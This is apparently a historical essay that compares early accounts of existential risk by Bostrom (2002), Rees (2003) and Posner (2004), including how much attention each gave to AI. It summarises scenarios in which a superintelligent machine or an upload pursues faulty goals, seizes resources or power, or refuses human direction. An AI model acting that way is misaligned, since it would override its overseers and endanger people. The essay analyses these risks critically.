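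The grouping also affects which safeguards look adequate. Brown and Duguid argued that people can control a replicator by controlling the surroundings it depends on. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and artificial replicators would at first survive only in carefully controlled conditions. This is a reasonable answer to grey goo but a poor one to a machine that can plan, which might change its surroundings or persuade people to do it. Brown and Duguid did not rely on this argument for intelligent robots, but instead doubted that anyone would build them soon.

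Copying could still make AI more dangerous, but probably through software, because a program can spread across a network far faster than a robot can build another robot. Joy had worked on networks for 25 years and knew this, but he set it aside because he thought runaway copying on a network could at worst disable machines or bring the network down. That is true of a simple computer virus, but it would not be true of a program as intelligent as the robots he expected by 2030.

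Joy's other reasons for grouping the three technologies are more convincing. Companies were developing AI for profit, its peaceful and harmful uses were hard to separate, and ideas and programs are easier to copy than uranium is to refine. These features make all three technologies difficult to control, but they do not explain why an intelligent machine would be dangerous.

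## Nick Bostrom's ranked list (2002)

Joy grouped intelligent robots with engineered diseases and nanomachines because all three might copy themselves. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom warned that people might build an extremely powerful machine and give it the wrong goals, a danger that does not depend on copying. He also ranked the hazards by probability, which neither Leslie nor Joy had done, and placed AI fourth.

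Bostrom's ranking covers "bangs", his term for disasters in which intelligent life that began on Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. The table lists them in his order, with the approximate length of each entry.

| Rank | Hazard | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology | 337 |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust | 152 |
| 3 | Shutdown of a simulation we live in | 200 |
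| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence | 89 |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent | 213 |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (grey goo) | 260 |
| 7 | Something unforeseen | 222 |
| 8 | Physics disasters | 276 |
| 9 | Naturally occurring disease | 57 |
| 10 | Asteroid or comet impact | 172 |
| 11 | Runaway global warming | 64 |

### How much weight the order can bear

Bostrom offered the order as a starting point for discussion and gave no probability for any single entry. The list therefore doesn't show whether he thought nuclear war was slightly more likely than badly programmed superintelligence to cause extinction, or ten times more likely. Swapping two neighbouring entries would contradict little else in the paper.

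The gap between superintelligence in fourth place and asteroids in tenth is more significant because Bostrom argued separately that the greatest risks come from advanced civilisation. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with new technologies. He did not consider this record conclusive, since people could only find themselves on a planet where life had survived, however rare such planets might be.

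The simulation entry rests on an argument Bostrom had recently put forward himself. A future civilisation might have enough computing power to run many detailed simulations of its ancestors. Most minds like those of people today would then be simulated, and whoever ran the simulation could stop it. Bostrom thought it would be dishonest to omit this hazard unless someone refuted the argument. Without this entry, superintelligence would rank third, behind nanotechnology and nuclear war. In either case AI ranks above engineered pathogens, although Leslie, writing in the same year, judged biological warfare the most likely cause of extinction.

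Bostrom's high ranking applied to machines far more intelligent than people, which would not need to fight humans on equal terms. In a footnote, he rated the chance that robots of roughly human intelligence would exterminate humanity in a conventional war as extremely small, though he noted that the idea was common in the mass media.

### Ninety words on superintelligence

The eleven entries total about 2,040 words. Superintelligence is the ninth longest entry, with 4 percent of the words. The two nanotechnology entries together have 29 percent, and the entry on physics disasters is three times as long as the one on superintelligence, even though Bostrom ranked it four places lower.

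Much of the extra length under nanotechnology comes from an argument that two rival states with the technology would each have strong reasons to build more weapons and to strike first in a crisis. Bostrom took this argument from a paper Mark Gubrud had given at a nanotechnology conference. He had less to draw on for superintelligence. He cited seven works by writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil when he mentioned its creation, but only Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI* (2001) for further analysis of how its goals might go wrong.

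The entry's only example is a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculating device. Bostrom described the error as raising a subgoal, which is worth pursuing only for the sake of something else, to the status of a supergoal. The person who poses the problem wants an answer, but she would give it up to stay alive. If the answer is the machine's supergoal, no other goal counts against pursuing it. Presumably, the machine would then seek more computing power to improve its chance of a solution, and it could use any matter as raw material, including the person who asked.

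Such a machine could understand that nobody wanted this and carry on anyway. Greater intelligence would not correct the error, but would only make the machine better at pursuing the goal it already had. The example leaves open how likely designers are to make such a mistake, and whether they would notice it while the machine was still weak enough to switch off. Whether they would notice in time depends on how quickly a machine could become powerful. Bostrom did not describe how a mind might quickly gain power until later in the paper, when he discussed disasters short of extinction.

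### Crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided those other disasters into three categories. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity never reaches posthumanity, his term for a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. The causes he listed include exhausted resources, a world government that stops progress, and technology that proves too difficult. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things that people value.

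Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs, and AI hardly features in his list of crunches. In a footnote, he considered a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, but he classified this as a shriek unless the machine was too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself.

Bostrom listed three shrieks besides a catch-all for unforeseen dangers, and each involves AI or something close to it. The longest entry, at 247 words, concerns an "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer by imitating the original brain's processes. An upload would be easier to improve than a brain, because it could run faster or use more hardware. Past a certain point it might start an intelligence explosion like the one Good described, but beginning with a copied human instead of a designed machine. If this happened suddenly, one upload could become superhuman while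 everyone else remained at roughly human level. It might then invent new technologies, stop anyone else from uploading, and shape the future to suit its preferences.

The upload scenario is the paper's fullest account of how any mind could gain overwhelming power, a step missing from the superintelligence entry. An upload is not AI in the ordinary sense, and Bostrom treated uploading and artificial intelligence as separate routes to superintelligence. But self-improvement would work in much the same way for a program that people had written.

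In the entry on flawed superintelligence, a badly programmed machine takes over and carries out its faulty goals, as in the bang, but some form of posthuman life exists afterwards. Bostrom therefore split the same engineering mistake between bangs and shrieks according to how it ended, which lowers its apparent rank. For example, if he had given nuclear war a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and faulty superintelligence a 3 percent chance of causing extinction and a further 3 percent chance of leaving a stunted future, nuclear war would rank higher among the bangs even though superintelligence was the greater existential risk. Adding the categories together would also raise the total for nuclear war, because a war whose survivors never rebuilt would count as a crunch, but it would probably raise it less, since he thought crunches unlikely and gave the shrieks "substantial probability".

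The last of the three is a repressive world government. Bostrom imagined that a small group might form one by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals. The machine would do exactly what its owners intended, so better programming would not help. The danger would come from the owners' values and from no one being able to oppose them. In 1986, Drexler had worried about a state with advanced AI, but his state used many machines to watch and replace its citizens. In Bostrom's version, one machine that arrives suddenly could be enough to take over the world.

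### Evolution among machine minds

The main risk in Bostrom's "whimpers" category is a slow loss of values through evolution. He set out the reasoning in an appendix of about 750 words, which he described as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof.

Human evolution is slow mainly because people take at least fifteen years to reproduce. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also foresee some of the changes that competition would favour and make them at once. Evolution in a posthuman world could therefore be very fast, and it might reward activities that people do not value. Bostrom's "hobbyists", minds that spend part of their resources on unproductive activities, would be at a disadvantage against minds that spent everything on production or growth. People enjoy play, for example, presumably because it was useful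 to their ancestors, but it may not stay useful. The most successful minds of the future might not even be conscious.

How bad this would be depends partly on property rights. If the law protected property almost perfectly, even across cosmic distances, the hobbyists would keep what they had but own a shrinking share of the total. This might or might not count as a whimper. Without that protection, more efficient competitors could drive them to extinction. A society could tax those competitors to support the hobbyists, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that the only way to avoid such an outcome might be a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level of organisation. A democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence could be one.

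In this argument, machine minds help cause the disaster, and one of them might also prevent it. Each mind could do what its designer wanted, unlike the machine with faulty goals in the mathematical example, and competition would still remove whatever gave no competitive advantage. Bostrom thought the process might take a long time but called it a "weighty concern" for long-term strategy, since early choices could put civilisation on a path it could not leave.

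AI is thus a cause of disaster in three of the four categories, a wider role than any other technology has in the paper. Nanotechnology has two entries among the bangs, but it appears in the shrieks only as something a dominant upload might perfect. High-energy physics appears among the bangs, and again among the whimpers in case a distant alien civilisation destroys the vacuum. Genetic engineering could produce a doomsday virus, but in the crunches Bostrom mentioned it as a remedy that parents might use to counter any decline in human intelligence. AI's fourth place reflects only its chance of causing sudden extinction, so it understates how much of the total danger Bostrom connected with AI. Because he did not combine the categories into one ranking, the paper does not show whether AI would have come first overall.

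### The estimate of at least 25 percent

Bostrom described two ways to estimate the overall risk. The direct way is to assign a probability to each disaster and subtract their sum from one, which leaves the chance of success. Bostrom ranked the disasters without assigning probabilities. The indirect way is to reason from general facts about the world, such as the lack of any sign of alien civilisations. This lack implies that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. If humanity has not yet passed that step, its prospects are poor. Bostrom thought that several steps in the evolution of life, such as the first self-copying molecules, were hard enough to explain why no one has seen alien civilisations, so he drew only subtle hints from the argument.

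Bostrom did not use the doomsday argument, which had raised Leslie's estimate from 5 percent to 30. He thought it might be sound in theory but that humanity's actual situation did not meet its conditions. He gave more weight to his simulation argument. If people do not live in a simulation, he reasoned, then almost no civilisations reach the posthuman stage, or almost none of those that do contain individuals who run many simulations of their ancestors. Either possibility rules out some of the more hopeful futures.

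After weighing all this, Bostrom settled on a minimum of 25 percent for the risk and thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. He added that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the risk were about 1 percent. In a 2006 talk, available as IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he described his figure and those of Leslie and Rees as "grabbed from a hat, to some extent".

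Bostrom's figure of 25 percent sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk from AI, because it was his minimum and covered the shrieks and whimpers as well as the bangs. If the bangs alone added up to 25 percent, badly programmed superintelligence could account for at most a quarter of that, or about 6 percent, because he ranked three other hazards at least as high.

### Force against nanotechnology, haste for superintelligence

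In the paper's policy section, Bostrom called for more research on existential risks and an international framework to share the cost of reducing them. His most drastic proposal was for a scenario in which a leading laboratory had just built a nanotechnology assembler, destructive replicators were much easier to make than defences against them, and enough research was public for other laboratories to catch up soon. He argued that somebody would eventually release a replicator, so responsible countries would have to restrict the technology until defences were ready. If a country refused to join them and persuasion failed, he thought they should be willing to use force, even before it had attacked anyone. He argued that going ahead without adequate regulation would endanger the world more than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions".

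Bostrom spent more than 600 words on this case and did not extend it to AI, although some of the same conditions could hold there, since a single badly programmed superintelligence might be fatal and a laboratory in any country might build it. Including the proposal for force, the paper has between 1,200 and 1,400 words on nanotechnology. It has about as many on AI if the shrieks, the appendix and the policy advice are counted. The space given to the two differs greatly only in the list of bangs.

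Bostrom also left AI out of the direct measures he recommended against specific hazards, so it was a far lower priority than its rank suggests. Besides asteroid tracking and the watchdog for physics experiments, he wanted better monitoring and stockpiles against epidemics. He had nothing to add to the large literature on nuclear war. He suggested a coordinated global strategy for nanotechnology and the evolutionary whimper, which is the closest the list comes to machine minds, but the list includes no measure to stop people from giving a superintelligence the wrong goals.

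Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, as part of a policy he called "differential technological development". He argued that because bans on profitable technologies would be evaded, governments should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. Vaccines should come before new biological weapons, and defences against replicators before the replicators.

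Superintelligence had its own dangers, but Bostrom thought humanity would have to face them "at some point no matter what". Having it sooner would help with everything else, because it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology so much that the dangerous gap between replicators and defences would be short. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed a possible exception if uploading was the better route to superintelligence, because nanotechnology would make that route much easier.

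The argument works if superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Suppose that other hazards carry a 1 percent risk of disaster each year until then, and that superintelligence itself carries a 20 percent risk. Humanity's chance of avoiding disaster is 80 percent if superintelligence arrives now and about 72 percent if it arrives in ten years, so haste is better. But if researchers could use those ten years to cut the risk from superintelligence to 5 percent, the chance with a delay would be about 86 percent, and waiting would be better. Bostrom did not discuss this possibility, although it fits his own policy. Methods for giving a machine safe goals are a protective technology, and by his reasoning they should be developed before superintelligence.

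### The 2001 draft and the 2006 talk

Nanotechnology may be prominent in the paper partly because of its first audience. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Bangs, Whimpers, Shrieks, and Crunches* (2015), Bostrom gave a talk of that title in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. In a note to the institute about the written version, he said that destructive uses of nanotechnology received "particular attention" and that he hoped the paper might become one of the institute's white papers (*Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*).

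When Bostrom announced the draft on a mailing list in May 2001, its abstract named nanotechnology and machine intelligence as the sources of unprecedented risk. The published abstract kept both and added nuclear holocaust as an example of a well-known threat. A footnote mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001, so he also revised the text after them. There is no good evidence that he changed the order of the list, for example by moving nuclear war up, because neither the announcement nor the footnote gives the draft's ranking.

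In a mailing-list discussion in February 2002, Finney thought the most likely causes of extinction within a century were biological or ecological disaster, nanotechnology and runaway AI, but he was "not sure how to rank their likelihood". Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence replied, recommending Bostrom's paper as one of the more definitive works on the subject.

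The order had changed by 2006, when Bostrom spoke at a conference that the same institute hosted. The IEET transcript lists badly programmed superintelligence second among the bangs, after nanotechnological weapons and ahead of simulation shutdown and then nuclear war. Bostrom said that the listing was partly arbitrary and did not show which risks were greatest at the time. Nanotechnological weapons, for example, did not yet exist. He was asking what might ever cause an existential disaster, and he thought the nuclear arsenals of the day probably would not.

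The rise from fourth to second is therefore only weak evidence that he had become more afraid of AI, especially because the talk was about AI and the hosts worked on it. He had also added research on "Friendly AI" to his list of possible measures, alongside disease surveillance, asteroid mapping and nanotechnology safety, though he did not say that any of these was the best use of money.

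## Martin Rees's Our Final Century (2003)

Unlike Bostrom the year before, Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, did not rank the hazards he described. The book's prologue and chapter lengths, along with his lectures and interviews from the same period, give some idea of where he put AI. He had wanted to call the book *Our Final Century?*, but his British publisher dropped the question mark and his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

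In the prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reprints, Rees set aside nuclear weapons, terrorism and inequality because many people were already writing about them, and focused on less familiar dangers. He wrote that engineered airborne viruses could wipe out populations, that new techniques might change human character, and that people "may even one day be threatened" by rogue nanomachines or superintelligent computers.

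Computers therefore came last of the four. Rees had just said that some of the new threats had already arrived while others were "still conjectural", and his wording became more tentative as the list went on, so he probably ordered the dangers from nearest to most speculative rather than from worst to mildest. AI was not the remotest hazard he mentioned, since he then discussed physics disasters in a separate paragraph, as risks that nobody could completely exclude.

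Two weeks before the book went on sale, Rees summarised it in a short article for Times Higher Education, *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003). He repeated the warnings about viruses and human character almost word for word, but left out the nanomachines and the superintelligent computers. The "cyber" threats he mentioned were attacks by the kind of person who writes computer viruses.

### How many pages AI received

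AI has no chapter of its own. These are the chapters that deal mainly with particular hazards, with their page numbers in the American edition.

| Chapter | Main subject | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Shock | Changes to human beings; superintelligent machines | 9–24 | 16 |
| The Doomsday Clock | Nuclear weapons | 25–40 | 16 |
| Post-2000 Threats: Terror and Error | Attacks and accidents with new technology | 41–60 | 20 |
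| Baseline Natural Hazards | Asteroid impacts | 89–98 | 10 |
| Human Threats to Earth | Environmental damage | 99–114 | 16 |
| Extreme Risks: A Pascalian Wager | Physics experiments | 115–134 | 20 |

The book runs to 188 pages from prologue to epilogue. The chapter "Technology Shock" takes up about 9 percent of them, which is an upper limit for the book's discussion of machines. The real share must be smaller, because Rees opened the chapter with a lecture H. G. Wells gave in 1902 and also discussed ways science might alter people. Even if machines filled half the chapter, they would take up eight pages, fewer than asteroids do.

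These lengths partly reflect what Rees knew best. The three chapters before the epilogue, on the limits of science, humanity's place in the cosmos and life beyond Earth, total 44 pages, more than twice as many as any single hazard gets. In *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review for The Independent, Turney (2003) complained that Rees's cosmological interests gradually took over.

### The last invention

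At the start of "Technology Shock", Rees wrote that a superintelligent machine "could be the last invention humans ever make". Good had said much the same in 1965, with the condition that the machine be docile. Rees seems to have meant something milder than human extinction, though without Good's condition the line sounds like a prediction of it. In *Science in a Complex World*, a lecture he gave in London in June 2004, he explained that such computers would take over inventing, design still more intelligent machines and make the new scientific discoveries themselves, but he did not say that they would kill anyone.

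Rees was also sceptical that superintelligence would happen. In the lecture he attributed the idea to "rather flaky futurologists who are normally found in California", and called it "probably science fiction", though he did not think anyone could be absolutely sure. He had little faith in forecasts either way, and reminded his audience that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, had dismissed getting energy from the atom as moonshine.

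Rees took Joy's essay seriously, but he said that computers taking over still seemed rather like science fiction, while the danger from biotechnology "already looms large". He also rejected relinquishment, because most discoveries have both good and harmful uses that scientists cannot predict. The inventors of the laser, for example, did not foresee that surgeons would use it on detached retinas. He thought that even if countries agreed to restrict a line of research, the rules would be as hard to enforce as the drug laws.

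In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, Rees even gave information technology as a reason for optimism. He said that it and miniaturisation were the fastest-developing technologies, and that both could improve people's lives without using more raw materials. Drexler and Joy had warned that much the same two technologies could lead to thinking machines and grey goo. Rees saw those dangers too, but he was also worried about the environment, and he saw computers as part of the solution to that problem.

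In a review on his own website, also titled *Our Final Century*, Campbell (2003) noticed a "rather dubious comfort" in Rees's account. If the near-term fears came true, technology would never advance far enough for supercomputers to take over. This is a reason to rank AI low among twenty-first-century risks even if the machines would be very dangerous. If there were a 50 percent chance that another catastrophe stopped technological progress first, and a superintelligent machine, once built, had a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, the risk from the machine would be 10 percent. But that holds only if progress never resumes. If the survivors rebuilt, they would face the same machine a few generations later, and the risk would again be close to 20 percent.

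### Even odds for civilisation

In his most famous sentence, Rees put the odds that "our present civilisation" would last until 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". He thought human extinction much less likely than the collapse of civilisation. When Vision's interviewers asked whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no. He meant a 50 percent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He said so again in a lecture at Harvard, *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014): "I didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out."

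Rees estimated in 2004 that an all-out nuclear war during the Cold War would have killed a billion people. A disaster on that scale would be a global catastrophe, but billions of people would survive it, and under Bostrom's definition it would be existential only if humanity never recovered its potential. Someone could accept Rees's even odds and still put the chance of extinction at 1 percent.

Many readers misread Rees's 50 percent figure as humanity's chance of surviving the century. King (2003) wrote in *Worst possible scenarios*, published in The Spectator, that humankind had "no more than a 50-50 chance of surviving another 100 years". The publisher's synopsis presents the figure the same way, and a British edition of *Our Final Century* has the subtitle "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". Yetman (2026) repeated the misreading in November 2026, in *A Scientist From The Early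 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*. The philosopher A. C. Grayling was more careful in Literary Review, qualifying the 50 percent chance of surviving with "at least without one or more major catastrophes".

The mistake is easy to make because Rees placed the odds just before a passage about whether life would fill the cosmos or disappear from it, and because he wrote elsewhere in the prologue that a single error might "do us all in".

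The estimate is also not comparable to Leslie's, although Bostrom listed the two together in 2009. Leslie estimated the risk of extinction, while Rees estimated the risk that civilisation would collapse, a much less complete disaster. Rees's risk per century was seven times as high, but he was not necessarily more pessimistic about human survival. Leslie had used the doomsday argument to raise his figure. According to Campbell, Rees was not entirely convinced by the argument but admitted that its flaw was hard to identify. It would not have given his estimate much support anyway, because it concerns how many humans will ever live, and a civilisation can collapse without reducing that number to what the argument predicts.

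### The hazards behind the odds

Rees did not divide the 50 percent among his hazards, but he made clear which worried him most. He called the risk of nuclear war a baseline. The immediate danger had receded, but a new rivalry between great powers could bring it back later in the century. Some officials who had run Cold War policy put the total risk of nuclear war during those years as high as 50 percent, so even odds for a whole century were close to what experts already said about the past. Rees also pointed out that a small yearly risk adds up. A risk of about 0.7 percent a year is enough to produce even odds over a century.

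Rees expected other threats to overshadow the nuclear one, and to come from individuals or small groups. Much as Joy had, he argued that advanced technology would give a lone fanatic destructive power that only governments had previously held. He imagined "millions of independent fingers" on the button of a doomsday machine. If a million people had such a button and each had a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would press it that year would be about 63 percent. Rees thought a situation this extreme might be too unstable ever to come about, but he expected that within perhaps a decade some individuals would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks.

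Rees thought an attack would most likely be biological. King repeated his example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members went to Africa in the 1990s to look for the Ebola virus but failed to find it. A later group might be able to assemble the virus in a home laboratory from DNA ordered over the internet. Rees also worried about accidents, and Turney judged that "bio-error or bio-terror" alarmed Rees more than anything else in the book. In 2002 Rees had publicly made a $1,000 bet, which he hoped to lose, that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020.

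AI could have contributed little to odds reached this way. Rees feared people who would use technology as a weapon or lose control of a germ, and neither requires a machine with its own goals. Apart from the brief mention of superintelligent computers, the only computer accident in the prologue is a "devastating software error", which he gave as an example of what could go wrong even in a well-run institution.

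Rees's remedies also had little to do with AI. He wanted a smaller gap between rich and poor, so that fewer people would feel embittered, and he was willing to consider much more intrusive surveillance. Surveillance might catch a bioterrorist, but it would be less useful against a superintelligent machine unless it also covered the laboratories that might build one. Turney and Campbell thought Rees was better at describing dangers than at solving them, and this was true of hazards he considered far more urgent than AI.

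### Why physics disasters got a whole chapter

Rees said accelerator disasters might be "exceedingly unlikely", but he gave physics experiments 20 pages, as many as he gave terror and error and twice as many as he gave asteroids. He explained in the prologue that these cases raise "in extreme form" the question of who should decide whether to run an experiment that has a real scientific purpose and a tiny chance of destroying everything.

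The chapter title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies a finite stake. In *End of the world?*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Park explained that the version for disasters multiplies the probability by the number of people who would die. About six billion people were alive in 2003, so a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone means 600 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance means six. These figures leave out everyone who might have lived later, and Rees thought life's future could be longer than its past.

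The test case was a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which physicists designed to recreate conditions just after the Big Bang. Before it started, some of them asked whether it might destroy the Earth. Rees was among those who had offered the reassurance that cosmic rays strike even very dense stars without turning them into strangelets.

It is harder to say how much reassurance the public should demand. In the Harvard lecture, Rees noted that some people would accept a risk of one in ten million, because a large asteroid is more likely than that to strike in any given year. Others might insist on one in a billion or one in a trillion. But he doubted that physicists could honestly promise such figures at the frontier of their knowledge. He said he would feel uncomfortable telling a congressional committee that the chance he was wrong was really less than one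 in a billion. He also thought the experiment was very unlikely to lead to a new source of energy, so the decision meant comparing two very unlikely outcomes. Posner tried to settle such comparisons with cost-benefit analysis.

A few physicists can choose to run a collider whose risk everyone shares, whereas nobody chooses an asteroid impact. Park thought the most important question in the book was who should decide whether to take such risks. He also warned that too much caution harms people. He argued that if HIV had appeared ten years earlier, scientists could not have identified the infection until people had full-blown AIDS, and the epidemic would have been far worse.

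Rees's reasons for the chapter apply to superintelligent machines at least as well. A small group of engineers could build one, and the whole world would bear the consequences. In 2004 he urged caution about experiments that create conditions with no precedent in nature, and a machine able to redesign itself would have no such precedent. "Probably science fiction" is also a weaker dismissal than "exceedingly unlikely". Rees probably treated the two risks differently because the collider was a particular machine with a starting date, and someone could have refused to switch it on. Nobody in 2003 was about to switch on a superintelligence, so there was no comparable decision to argue about.

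Rees has since treated AI as a more serious risk. In *What the future looks like* (2009), he conceded that the flaky futurologists "aren't always wrong". In the 2014 lecture he discussed machines whose goals might conflict with human wishes, although his "worst nightmare" was still an environmental fanatic with an engineered virus. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), written after he had helped to found a centre for existential risk at Cambridge, he said that concerns about advanced AI were rising on the agenda, "and rightly". The publisher's description of his 2018 book *On the Future* lists AI among its main subjects.

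## Richard Posner's Catastrophe (2004): cost-benefit analysis and the place of AI

Rees had left open how to weigh a tiny chance of destroying the world against the value of an experiment. Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago who had built his reputation on applying economics to law, thought cost-benefit analysis could help. In *Catastrophe* he put a price on human extinction and multiplied it by the probability of a disaster to compare the danger with the cost of reducing it. AI was not among the four hazards he analysed in detail.

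Rosen (2004), in *Risky Business*, traced Posner's book to Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*, a novel in which humanity dies out in a world of bioterrorism and uncontrolled technology. Posner sorted his catastrophes by cause. The table follows Stone's (2005) account in *Anti-Prognostication*, a review for the University of Miami's law journal.

| Class | Hazards | Analysed in detail |
|---|---|---|
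| Natural catastrophes | Pandemics, earthquakes, volcanoes, asteroids | Asteroids |
| Scientific accidents | Particle accelerators, nanomachines, genetically modified organisms, AI | Particle accelerators |
| Other unintended man-made catastrophes | Global warming, loss of biodiversity | Global warming |
| Intentional catastrophes | Bioterrorism | Bioterrorism |

Posner did not choose the four hazards with the worst outcomes. He put the cost of catastrophic warming at a permanent loss of a fifth of economic output. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) doubted that this loss was severe enough to meet Posner's own definition of a catastrophe. Conquest by robots would be far worse, but Parson says Posner set it aside because it would take decades of scientific progress to become a real threat.

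### Robots as a scientific accident

Joy had grouped robots with nanotechnology because both might copy themselves. Posner's reason was that technology would cause the disaster in each case, so he thought slowing the technology might be the right response.

Posner thought that robots as intelligent as humans might arrive within decades, and more intelligent ones soon afterwards. People might then become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", because the robots might care as little about humans as humans do about other primates. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (Mises Daily, 2006) quotes a passage in which he imagined that they might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". He thought robots could be destructive without being conscious or having emotions, and that unless they were programmed carefully, they might destroy indiscriminately and turn on their makers.

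Posner gave several reasons to think that machines could win such a contest. One was that IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Posner argued that because chess is modelled on war, robots several generations later might be able to beat any nation in a real war. He conceded that chess players have a limited number of moves and no shortage of supplies. Stone added that they can also see the whole board, which generals cannot, and suggested poker as a closer comparison. Posner also compared robots to genetically modified salmon that escape and outcompete wild ones, much as Drexler had expected machines to outcompete living things. He thought Kurzweil was probably right that a computer that reached human intelligence would "necessarily roar past it".

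Luke Muehlhauser compared these views with those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He found much of Posner's analysis consistent with theirs, although Posner seemed not to know their work or that of Good, Moravec and Joy. Posner appeared to know only Kurzweil's writing on the subject.

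If Posner reached similar conclusions on his own, that is some evidence that the worry did not depend on one small circle's assumptions. But he was not completely isolated from that circle. Kurzweil had also been the source of Joy's alarm, and Posner's discussion of accelerators quoted Rees's book, which also discusses superintelligent machines.

Muehlhauser also found an important difference between Posner's view and that of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Posner worried that robots would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that a machine could be dangerous without rebelling, because almost any goal would give it a reason to take resources that people need. Posner's remark about careless programming is closer to their view, since a badly programmed robot could cause destruction while following its program exactly.

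### How much of the book concerns AI

Muehlhauser wrote that Posner discussed the risks of AI "at some length". But Peter (2005) was disappointed that Posner gave them so little attention, in a review titled *Catastrophe* on the Bayesian Investor blog.

Stone's page references show that Peter was right about the book as a whole. Stone cites page 38 for genetically modified organisms, pages 40 and 41 for extraterrestrials, pages 41 and 42 for robots, and page 44 onward for global warming. The main discussion of robots can therefore fill at most about five of the book's 322 pages, or 1.6 percent. A seven-page discussion of disaster films also covers *The Matrix*, in which machines enslave humanity. Even if all seven pages were about robots, the total would be under 4 percent. By the same references, the book has at least 23 pages on global warming and at least 17 on accelerators.

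Muehlhauser's description is fair only compared with shorter treatments. Bostrom's 2002 entry on badly programmed superintelligence had 89 words, so even two or three pages would be much longer.

The publisher also dropped robots from its description of *Catastrophe* between the first edition and the 2005 paperback. The first edition's description, which Labyrinth Books reproduces, includes "conquest by superintelligent robots" among the possible extinction events. The paperback's description keeps asteroids, global warming, nanomachines, bioterrorism and particle accelerators.

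Posner also gave AI low priority. He proposed scientific training for law students, a special court for scientific disputes and a centre to assess catastrophic risks. All of these might have helped with AI, but none was specific to it. Peter guessed that Posner had neglected AI because it was an engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve. This doesn't fully explain the neglect, since deflecting an asteroid is also an engineering problem.

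### The price of human extinction

Economists estimate the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. In a chapter for the collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner gave the example of someone who would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. A group of 100,000 such people would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, so economists put the value of a life at $7 million, which was the median estimate for an American worker in the prime of life.

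For the least likely disasters, Posner cut the value of a life from $7 million to $50,000. One reason was that most people in the world earn much less than Americans. The other was that willingness to pay is not proportional to risk. At $7 million a life, fair payment for playing one round of Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death, would be about $1.2 million, but most people would demand far more. Posner argued that people accept very small risks, by contrast, for almost nothing.

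To estimate the cost of human extinction, Posner took the population at the time, about six billion, and doubled it as a "crude adjustment" for future generations. At $50,000 per life, the total for twelve billion lives was $600 trillion.

### The accelerator calculation

Posner applied this price to the Brookhaven collider that Rees had discussed. It had cost $600 million to build, and he expected it to operate for ten years at a cost of $130 million a year. He valued its benefits at $250 million a year, which he called a "wild guess". Earlier accelerator research had contributed to medical scanners and superconductors, but he thought this machine would mainly satisfy the curiosity of physicists and might be worth nothing to anyone else.

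Posner also needed the probability that the collider would produce a strangelet that consumed the Earth. One group of physicists had put the risk at no more than about 1 in 500 million a year. The laboratory's own team had offered several upper limits, one of which was equivalent to about 1 in 5 million a year. Posner chose 1 in 10 million a year as his best guess. Multiplying $600 trillion by that probability gives an expected cost of $60 million a year.

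Last, Posner discounted the costs and benefits, which means he gave them less weight the later they occurred. He used a rate of 3 percent a year, at which ten annual payments of $1 are worth about $8.50 today.

| | Each year | Over ten years, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | | $600 million |
| Running costs | $130 million | $1.1 billion |
| Expected cost of extinction | $60 million | $500 million |
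| Total cost | | $2.2 billion |
| Benefits | $250 million | $2.1 billion |

The collider's benefits would exceed its costs by about $400 million if there were no risk of extinction. Including that risk results in a net loss of about $100 million, so Posner concluded that the collider should close, at least temporarily.

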